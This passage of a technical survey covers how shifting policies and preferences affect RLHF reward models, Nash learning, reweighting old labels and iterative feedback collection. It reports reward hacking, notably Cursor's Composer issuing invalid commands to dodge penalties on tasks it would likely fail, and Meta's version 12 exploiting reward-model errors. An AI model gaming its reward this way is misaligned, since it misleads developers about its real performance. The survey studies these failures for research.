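They also used a survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as responses and estimated how much each political group liked each one. Moving a fifth of the samples from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count. They chose this question as an illustration and took the preference strengths from a fitted model, so the example shows that realistic opinions can produce a reversal, but not how often they do.

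Hidden context affects real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, and judged each response by the low end of its range. In the better of two versions, this cut the rate to 13% and made the model only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. The experiment varied the question raters answered, not the policy that wrote the responses.

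### Neither order is simply correct

A beats each of the other responses in a majority vote, so voting theorists would call it a Condorcet winner. But 45% of raters rank A last, and none rank B last. The rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so we can't tell from them which of the two would satisfy people more on average.

For example, suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 10 and 5. A's average value is then 5.5 and B's is 9.45. If the larger group instead values them at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group at 0, 2 and 1, A's average is still 5.5 but B's is only 1.45. Each group ranks the options in the same order in both cases, so every comparison gets the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there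 are.

They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly wealthy users. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the few who need it benefit enormously. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, affecting each response independently and with the same distribution, the Bradley-Terry order agrees with the order of average values under mild conditions. Disagreements about length or politeness probably violate this assumption, because the same hidden preference raises the value of some responses and lowers that of others.

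### Scoring pairs instead of responses

If the scores change because each one contains a hidden comparison with the sampled alternatives, an obvious remedy is to make the comparison explicit. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose training a preference model, which judges two responses together. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction for x against y is p(x ≻ y), no matter how often the developer sampled x or y, as long as both appeared. In the example, the preference model would learn 55%, 55% and 100% from any policy that writes all three responses.

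Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer who repeats the cycle of labelling and training would have to relearn a reward model each time, but could keep a preference model and add new data to it.

A preference model doesn't say which response to write, so they treat that choice as a game. Two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that raters prefer her policy's response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

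π\* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

For the three responses above, the equilibrium policy always writes A, whichever policy supplied the training pairs. This makes the result stable, but not necessarily good. In the first population above, A would give people an average value of 5.5, compared with 9.45 for B.

The equilibrium can also be a mixture. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three types of rater each care about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers Y to X, type 2 prefers X to Z, and type 3 prefers Z to Y. If 30% of raters are type 1, 35% are type 2 and 35% are type 3, X gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, so a policy that maximizes the score always writes X. If type 1 becomes slightly more common than the others, this policy switches entirely to Y. The Nash policy writes X 35% of the time, Y 35% and Z 30%, and these shares change gradually as the mix of raters changes.

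Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by sampling one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current and starting policies, then using the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward for the first. In a summarization test judged by a larger language model, the best version beat standard RLHF 60% of the time, while a version that compared the current policy only with itself won 49%. Munos and colleagues say the test was not meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two used different learned models and the settings were not tuned.

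### What a preference model still depends on

Munos and colleagues accept that with limited data or an imperfect model, the learned preferences "may still depend on the data distribution". In the example with three responses, if the policy writes C 1% of the time, 1,000 random pairs include only about 20 that compare C with something else. Distinguishing a 55% win rate for A over C from an even split takes about 400 labels on that pair. The developer would have too few labels to tell whether A beats C, and would have to rely on the network's prediction.

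Such an error does little harm while the policy avoids C, but a policy in training also produces responses that no earlier policy produced. The theory doesn't cover these new responses, because the proof applies only to pairs that the sampling policies can produce. A preference model can therefore still suffer from covariate shift. It may need more data than a reward model, because it has to learn about pairs instead of single responses. Like a reward model, a network that can't represent every preference exactly will also fit common pairs better than rare ones.

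A more basic limit is that a preference model protects against changes in which pairs the developer samples, but not against changes in p(x ≻ y) itself. If a rater used to prefer a smooth summary to an accurate one and now prefers the accurate one, her old label is wrong for a preference model too. The same happens if she judges half-finished work by what the current agent would do next and the agent changes, or if the developer hires raters with different tastes. If the developer then kept the old preference model and added new data, the model would average two standards.

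### How much satisfaction each method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly these methods can serve people who disagree. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to her own Bradley-Terry model. Her chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 is σ(β), so a larger β means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, given unlimited comparisons and the population that makes this ratio largest.

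If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If people choose the best response over the worst 99% of the time, β is about 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. Nash learning achieves it exactly, no matter how the developer draws the pairs or how close the policy must stay to its starting point. RLHF does worse, and its result depends on the sampling.

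| How the developer draws pairs | Must the policy stay near its starting point? | Worst-case distortion of RLHF for large β |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses independently, from any one source | No | Between about β and a multiple of β² |
| Both responses independently, from a source very unlike the starting policy | Yes | At least exponential in β |
| In pairs that tend to go together | Yes | No finite limit |

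The exponential case can arise when a developer trains a weak model on comparisons between a strong model's responses. Suppose β is 4.6, and 98% of the sampled responses are excellent answers, 1% are plain answers and 1% are niche answers. For 95% of people, an excellent answer is worth 1, a plain one 0.22 and a niche one 0. For the other 5%, a niche answer is worth 1 and the others 0.

Nearly every opponent is an excellent answer. Niche answers beat excellent ones 5.9% of the time and plain answers beat them 5.1% of the time, so niche answers score higher, even though plain answers would win about 70% of direct comparisons with niche ones. If the weak model can hardly ever write an excellent answer, RLHF will train it to write niche answers, which have an average utility of 0.05, rather than plain answers, which have 0.21. These numbers are invented, but they follow the construction in Gölz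 and colleagues' proof. The loss in utility grows quickly with β.

Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the response pairs come from the starting policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a partial answer from Oko and colleagues. If the developer draws both responses independently from the starting policy and cuts off extreme scores before training, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches Nash learning up to a constant factor. Much of RLHF's bad worst case therefore seems to come from comparing responses that the trained policy will rarely write.

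These guarantees are for the worst population, and we can infer little from them about a typical one. They also assume that each person's utilities stay fixed. But the dependence on sampling also matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so a model's position may depend partly on which rivals users see.

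### Copies in the dataset

A developer can also change the mix of opponents by accident. Near-copies spread across a dataset of pairs make one kind of opponent more common. This differs from the vote splitting that near-copies cause within one menu, which an earlier section explained. If the dataset contains one version each of A, B and C, then B scores highest. If it contains ten paraphrases of A, ten of B and one version of C, then C makes up less than 5% of the samples and A scores highest.

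Procaccia and colleagues call an algorithm robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing response hardly changes the scores. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training lacks this property and that a weighted version has it. The weighted version represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

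For example, three responses at corners of a square might have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-copy of the third, the first two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With standard training, romance scored highest on average until they added near-copies, and then art scored highest. With weighted training, the scores barely changed. The researchers set up this case to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is.

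The weighted scores approximate what the developer would get by sampling evenly from the whole space of possible responses. Weighting therefore replaces an accidental sampling distribution with one that depends on how the developer measures similarity. It also can't restore a response that has disappeared from the data. If the policy stops writing C, the weighting assigns C's part of the space to whichever remaining response is nearest.

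### Sampling from the current policy

Brodkey and colleagues (October 2026) compared two ways to choose pairs of responses while a policy is learning. Passive sampling picks every pair equally often. Policy-adaptive sampling draws one response from the current policy and the other at random from the rest, so responses the policy is likely to give appear more often.

Their algorithm, which is related to Nash learning, can give different responses to overlapping groups of users, such as parents and coffee experts. With m possible responses, the number of comparisons it needs for a given accuracy grows with m − 1 under adaptive sampling and with m(m − 1)/2 under passive sampling. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

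They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees and on a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means the policy does as well as the best single mix of responses for that group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
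| Group-based learning, passive sampling | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Group-based learning, adaptive sampling | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Adaptive sampling gave a small but statistically clear improvement. On the answers, it matched passive sampling's final result with half as many comparisons. On the coffees, it had no consistent advantage early in training. Serving groups differently made much more difference than the choice of pairs. The experiment used only four or six options, so it couldn't test the predicted advantage for large sets.

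Drawing pairs from the current policy doesn't bias this algorithm, because it estimates how each response does against that policy and corrects for the probability of sampling each pair. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry score doesn't include this correction, so the same sampling could reverse the order of A and B. The result therefore supports adaptive sampling for methods that work on pairs, but not for fitting a reward model.

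### Whether any sampling distribution is right

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this question for identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that maximizes the average win rate directly. Its best policy is

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(k × Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y)),

where π_ref is the policy it must stay close to and k sets how strongly it follows the win rates. They prove that no fixed μ ranks the Condorcet winner first in every population that has one. For each such population, some μ does, and it can be one that favours the responses people prefer. But the developer would need to know those preferences already, or estimate them along the way. In the three-response example, any μ with less than 10% C puts A first.

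Every μ gives the same order when preferences satisfy strong transitivity. This means that if people prefer x to y and y to z, then x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Any population that fits the Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition, but the three-response example doesn't, because B always beats C while A beats C only 55% of the time. Even when the order doesn't depend on μ, the sizes of the gaps between scores do. When many responses are clearly bad and a few good ones compete, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps between their scores, so the policy becomes less varied.

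The right distribution of alternatives also depends on what the developer wants to know. Sampling alternatives from the current policy measures whether a response would improve on what users get now. A fixed set of alternatives makes scores comparable over time, but some may become irrelevant. A uniform sample of everything a model could write would consist mostly of bad responses, so it would reward a response for beating text that no user will see.

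The choice of opponents has lasting effects when each new policy supplies them for the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences run in a circle, the policy can oscillate forever. Suppose three responses form such a circle, each beating the next 70% of the time, and the developer keeps π_ref fixed. A policy that samples only from itself becomes unstable once k exceeds about 8.7. That threshold doubles if half the samples come from a fixed source that produces the three responses equally often. If each round instead uses the latest policy as π_ref, any amount of sampling from the current policy makes it unstable. When preferences satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity, using the latest policy as π_ref leads the policy to write only the top response.

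The researchers simulated these loops on human ratings of four responses per prompt, with 118 circular cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillation and collapse both increased as the policy relied more on its own outputs. They picked a quality such as correctness at random for each pair, so these counts don't show how often real preferences are circular.

The response that the loop favors can also change partway through. Suppose A, B and C start out equally common, k is 2, and each round uses the latest policy both as π_ref and as the source of opponents. B gains on A for three rounds, until C falls below 10%. A then gains on B, overtakes it in the ninth round and eventually replaces it completely. If the developer instead takes half of the opponents from the original policy, C always makes up at least a sixth of them, and the policy ends up writing only B.

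## When old labels can be reused for a new policy

Few developers can afford a full set of new human comparisons every time the policy changes, so most keep using old labels. Most methods for reusing these labels can handle a change in the outputs (covariate shift) but not a change in how people judge the same outputs (concept shift).

### How a reward model ages

Covariate shift makes a reward model less accurate as the policy changes. Training against the reward model makes this worse, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

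*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) splits a response's score into its true value and an error. Training raises the total, whether the increase comes from true value or from error. Suppose the starting policy writes two equally good responses equally often, and the reward model overrates one by a point and underrates the other by a point. The average error on the starting policy's responses is then zero. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has strength 0.5, the policy that scores best after the penalty writes the overrated response e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the other, and the average error on its responses is +0.96.

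In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward overoptimization by using a large, fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As they trained a policy against a smaller reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores fell. Many later experiments use the same set-up.

Meta ran into this problem with a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model. For most successful versions, the reward model scored the new version's responses above the old one's 50% to 65% of the time. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on conversations from users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In a week-long test with real users, version 12 barely changed how many people engaged with the characters (+0.05%), and those people engaged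 slightly less (−2.9%). It also used far more emojis. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. That threshold rests largely on one failure, but it is reasonable to worry when a new policy's win rate is suddenly much higher than usual.

Reward models don't always become outdated this quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, and the researchers used these estimates as rewards to train a small language model. They had an answer key, so they could check the judge on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. However, a hundred steps is a short run, and correctness on questions with an answer key is probably easier to judge than a chatbot's charm.

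### Reweighting old comparisons

More labels on an old policy's outputs may not make a reward model accurate for a new policy. Suppose summaries get better with length up to 60 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If the old policy mostly wrote 20 to 60 words, the best fit adds points for length. For a new policy that writes 60 to 100 words, the best fit would subtract points. Another million labels on the old policy's outputs would still produce a reward model that adds them. Ackermann and colleagues identified this problem in reward models that can't match human preferences exactly. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it does not approach the right answer as the data grow.

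Their remedy, introduced in the first section, gives each old comparison a weight. For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π_new(y₁ | x) / π_old(y₁ | x)] × [π_new(y₂ | x) / π_old(y₂ | x)].

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the first response and half as likely to write the second, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In the length example, the few long summaries that the old policy wrote would dominate the fit, and the reward model would start to subtract points for length. For the responses A, B and C in the previous section, every comparison with C would get little weight once the policy had nearly stopped writing C, so A would overtake B as it does with fresh labels.

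Old labels can be reused only if the old data contain some outputs of the kind the new policy writes. In theory this condition always holds, because language models give every possible response some probability. In practice, if the old policy would write a certain kind of answer only once in a billion attempts, the dataset will almost certainly include none, so there will be no labels for that kind of answer to reweight.

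The weights can also vary enormously. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy is 5% more likely to write each token of a 100-token response, it is about 130 times as likely to write the whole response (1.05¹⁰⁰). A comparison between two such responses has a weight of about 17,000. A few labels, some of them possibly wrong, can then outweigh the rest of the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight.

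A common compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 keeps the full correction, and a power of 0 is the same as ordinary training. Powers in between correct for only part of the shift but make the result less erratic.

In principle, the reward model needs new weights after every policy update. That would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

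1. They train a reward model on the old comparisons in the ordinary way, and use it to train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. They calculate the weights for the resulting policy and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
3. They continue training the policy. The penalty now discourages it from moving away from where it stood at the start of this stage, instead of from the original policy.
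4. They repeat the second and third steps.

Training in three stages took 653 minutes on the hardware used, compared with 549 for ordinary training. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the final policy's response to a reference response from the dataset.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
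| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat, and each chat figure comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model for both the labels and the final verdicts, using three stages raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

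The weights probably didn't produce most of this improvement. In a separate run on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model and changed only the penalty's reference point, as in the third step. This raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full two-stage method reached 68.6%, only about a point more.

The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues divided the new probability by a blend of 90% old and 10% new probability, which caps the ratio at 10. They then raised this ratio to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002. A comparison that the new policy was a million times less likely to produce than the old one still had a weight of 0.99. Powers of up to 0.03 did no better. These results are better evidence for training in stages than for reweighting.

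The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network too small to represent them all. With unflattened weights, the policy got close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stopped improving early.

### The hidden assumption in the weights

As the first section explained, the formula for w leaves out the rater's chance of giving the recorded answer, because that chance cancels if it hasn't changed. If it has changed, the complete weight is

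w × P_new(answer) / P_old(answer).

Ackermann and colleagues use w alone, so their method corrects covariate shift and can't correct concept shift.

Suppose w is 1.5, and the rater from the first section, who compared a smooth summary with an accurate one, used to pick the smooth summary 70% of the time but now picks it 30% of the time. An old label should then have a weight of 1.5 × 0.3/0.7, or 0.64, if it favours the smooth summary, and 1.5 × 0.7/0.3, or 3.5, if it favours the accurate one. The method gives both labels a weight of 1.5. To calculate the right weights, the developer would have to ask the rater again to find out how often she now picks each summary.

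The assumption is most plausible for complete responses and questions of fact, and least plausible when people judge an agent against its usual behavior, as the virtual-dog experiment suggests they sometimes do.

The language model experiments could not have exposed this problem, because a fixed reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano supplied every label. Neither labeler's standard could shift as the policy improved.

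### Reward-model accuracy at Meta

CharacterFlywheel is one of the few papers with data on how labels from human raters age. From September to December 2024, Meta collected four batches of comparisons and, after each one, trained a new reward model on all the data collected so far. Nie and colleagues report how well each model predicted the raters' choices in every batch. Raters either read a finished conversation and judged the last response (static) or chatted with the character themselves and judged responses as they went (interactive).

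| New batch | Type | Accuracy before training on it | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Static | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November | Static | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| December | Static | 61.9% | 74.2% |
| October | Interactive | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | Interactive | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | Interactive | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The September model predicted 72.5% of the static choices in its own batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. On October's interactive chats, it did no better than guessing, which would give 50%. If the test comparisons were also in the training data, some of the recovery after retraining may be memorization, but the drop before retraining would still be real.

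These figures fit covariate shift and concept shift equally well. Covariate shift could explain the drop because each batch came from newer models and newer conversations, unlike those in the reward model's training data. Concept shift could also explain it. If the outputs had stayed the same and raters had reversed their answers on a random third of the pairs, accuracy would still have fallen from 72.5% to about 57%.

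Both kinds of change probably occurred. Meta kept its guidelines for raters mostly consistent, but changed some of the questions as the product gained features such as image generation. After version 12, it also adjusted the guidelines to discourage emojis. A response full of emojis could then lose a comparison it would have won before.

Another possible explanation is that the newer responses were more alike and therefore harder to tell apart. The table makes this less likely, because accuracy returned to its old level after retraining. If the pairs had simply become harder, accuracy should have stayed low.

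Nie and colleagues report that new data did not make the reward models worse on old batches. On a fixed set of comparisons from September, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.2%, after three more batches. They credit the consistent guidelines. This is some evidence against a complete reversal of standards, since a single reward model can't match two opposite labels for the same pair. But the batches contained different outputs, and a large model could learn to score old-style responses by the old standard and new-style responses by the new one. To tell the difference, Meta would have had to send some of the September pairs to raters again in December.

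Noisy labels can also hide changes in accuracy. Meta had three people judge each pair in one sample. Training a reward model on the unanimous pairs raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% when the test used only unanimous pairs. When the test used one rater's answer for each pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%. A developer who tests against one rater per pair could also miss a real decline.

Prompts can also become outdated, because in a chat the prompt contains the conversation so far, including what an earlier version of the model wrote. Starting from the same model, Meta compared training on conversations with its latest version to training on conversations with older versions. In a test with users, the newer conversations led to 10.6% deeper engagement. Reweighting the responses doesn't correct for outdated prompts, because the formula for w assumes that all the prompts come from the same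 source.

### Keeping old labels and adding new ones

A simulation supports Meta's practice of training on all the data collected so far. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than using only the latest round's or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

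A gold reward model also supplied the labels here. Its answers never changed, so every old label was still correct and could only add information. With human raters, some old labels may be out of date, but a developer who keeps only the latest round throws away many that are still good.

### Alignment collapse

Repeated retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the policy generates the outputs used to train the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues find a failure in this loop that they call alignment collapse, in which the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. New labels may correct the error there, but by then the policy is already shifting toward other overrated responses, so the reward model always lags behind the policy. If the reward model is too small, correcting one error may also introduce another.

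They treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting. Ordinary training ignores the response, since it treats the current scores as fixed. A policy that took it into account would maximize

r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

Here I(x, y) is how the reward model's parameters would change if response y counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the policy's average score. The second term therefore estimates how much training on y would raise or lower the policy's later scores. If y is overrated, an accurate label will tend to lower those scores, so the term acts as a penalty.

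The exact term is too expensive to calculate for a large model. When raters give scores, Gauthier and colleagues replace it with

−γ (r − U) ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the response's true value, ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training on the response changes its score, and γ sets the strength. Suppose a response has a score of 8 but is really worth 5, with ‖∇r‖² = 2 and γ = 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3, which brings the score down to 5. A response that correctly scores 6 has no penalty and now wins. They derive a similar penalty for pairwise comparisons, and call the method foresighted policy optimization.

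Developers don't know U, so another version of the method uses only the reward model's history. If a response's score fell when the reward model was last retrained, the old score was probably too high, and the method penalizes the response further. In a check against the simulated rater's preferences, this estimate got the direction of the error right about 93% of the time.

To test both versions, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight short responses to a prompt and learned from the one with the best adjusted score. The researchers then used another language model to compare the resulting models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

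| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Penalty using score history, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first row shows what the penalty could do with information that no real developer has. The second row shows the practical version, which has a modest lead. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The simulated rater also preferred whichever response it found more probable as text, which is only loosely related to truthfulness. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

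The exact term favours any response that would make the next reward model score the policy higher, whether or not the higher scores are warranted. The simplified penalty mostly avoids this problem. The analysis also assumes that a response's true value is fixed. If raters judge by contrast with what they have just read, a policy optimised over a long enough horizon could raise its later scores by writing badly now.

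Simpler remedies may work about as well. In a small simulation with a known optimum, standard training collapsed when the reward model had two layers of 32 units and trained on only the latest 50 examples. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely prevented the collapse. Keeping every past example let even the small network approach the optimum, but keeping the last 500 did not reliably help. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding about pooling and has the same limitation, which is that the true values never changed.

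### Retraining without new human labels

Some methods update the reward model on current outputs without asking anyone to judge them. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a policy improves with training, so its new response to a prompt should be better than its old one. They train the policy with the current reward model, pair each new response with the old one, and label the new one as preferred. They drop pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the old response, and stop if the new policy wins less than 60% of the time by that model's scores. They then retrain the reward model on these pairs, mixed with earlier pairs that the original reward model labelled.

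After two rounds, the eight-billion-parameter policy scored 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. The updated reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.2%.

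The method's weakness is its assumption that the newer policy is better. The new policy scores better on the old reward model because it was trained on that model. If it raised its score by exploiting an error in the model, the new labels repeat the error. Meta's version 12 would have passed the 60% check with its 70.7% win rate on user conversations, and the method would then have taught the next reward model to prefer version 12's responses. Shi and colleagues themselves warn of overoptimization if the rounds continue without limit.

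*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the reward model itself label the current policy's responses. The method compares each response's score with the average the reward model expects for that prompt, ignores responses close to the average, and trains the model to push the others' scores further apart. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. This training can sharpen distinctions the reward model already draws, but it will also further raise the score of any response the model confidently overrates.

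*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as an extra input, so that the reward model can adapt without full retraining. The same text can then get different scores depending on which policy wrote it. This might suit feedback that depends on the policy, but the paper's aim is to keep scores accurate as the policy's outputs change.

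If raters had come to prefer accurate summaries to smooth ones, none of these methods would detect the change, because none of them collects new feedback from raters.

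## Collecting feedback while the policy changes

A developer who asks raters for more feedback has to decide how often to ask, which outputs to show, what to compare them with, and what to tell the raters. Each choice affects what the new labels mean. Researchers have tested some of the options below, mostly with simulated raters, while others are inferences from findings in earlier sections.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

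According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) retrained their reward model in repeated rounds because it was unreliable on high-scoring responses, where it had little data. As a policy improves, it writes more of these responses, so labeling its current outputs supplies the missing data.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected feedback while training an early family of chat models. Raters supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta collected labels on responses from the latest models before each new round of training. It also set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing.

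Cursor, which makes a code editor, has since cut the cycle to about five hours for its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the next version. Cursor works this fast partly because policy-gradient updates, like those of COACH, need actions chosen by the current policy. The company points out that after one update to its autocomplete model, all the stored suggestions come from the previous policy.

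In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. There was no comparison with a slower schedule, so the figures don't show that five hours is better than a week.

Fast training on users' reactions also gave Composer more chances to exploit mistakes in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Both problems came from the rule that turned reactions into rewards, so Cursor had to change the rule, and fresher reactions would not have fixed either one.

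No published study seems to establish how often to refresh labels. A reasonable approach, though this is an inference, is to test the existing reward model on each new batch of comparisons before training on that batch. If each batch has 1,000 test comparisons and the model's accuracy is about 65%, chance alone will seldom make accuracy differ by more than 4 percentage points between two batches. A larger drop suggests that the old labels are no longer enough, but it doesn't identify the cause.

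The policy that each round starts from also matters. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, restarting each round from the original imitation-trained model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a bad reward model, even after the reward model improved. This seems to conflict with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose staged training continued from the latest policy and worked well. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy (β = 0.0001), which may have let their policies go further wrong in each round.

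### Which comparisons to ask for

In robotics, developers often train several reward models and ask the rater about the pairs on which those models disagree most. This often works little better than choosing pairs at random, even though the answers should teach the reward model a lot. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is because the pairs come from the agent's whole history, so many show behaviour that the current policy has abandoned. Answers about those pairs improve the reward model's predictions for behaviour the agent no longer produces.

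Their method, query-policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes:

1. It picks pairs at random from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten.
2. It takes half of the experience for updating the agent's value estimates from the same recent attempts.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into many shorter pairs with the same label.

Suppose the reward model's average error is ε over the situations that the current policy visits, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The average error in the policy's action values is then at most ε / (1 − γ), plus any error in estimating those values. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1. This bound covers only the evaluation of the current policy, so it doesn't include errors in situations the policy never visits. The reward model may still fail to recognize a better behaviour that the policy has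 hardly tried.

The table compares QPA with two earlier methods that choose pairs by disagreement. PEBBLE is the basic version, and SURF adds labels that the reward model predicts with confidence. The figures are average returns, except for door opening, where they are success rates.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
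| Cheetah running, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running, 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door opening, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the best average of the three methods on every task, but each average comes from only five runs, which varied widely. Adding only the first change to PEBBLE also raised returns considerably on three walking and running tasks, so the choice of pairs accounts for at least part of the gain. A program with access to the true reward gave all the answers, so fatigue and changing standards did not affect them.

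One drawback of asking only about recent behaviour is that two outputs from the same policy are often nearly alike. Reducing the store from ten attempts to five didn't always help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the pairs had become too similar to be informative. People also struggle to choose between such similar outputs. In *Llama 2*, raters chose the better of two responses and said how much better it was. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of their choices when they called the chosen response significantly better, but only 55% when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

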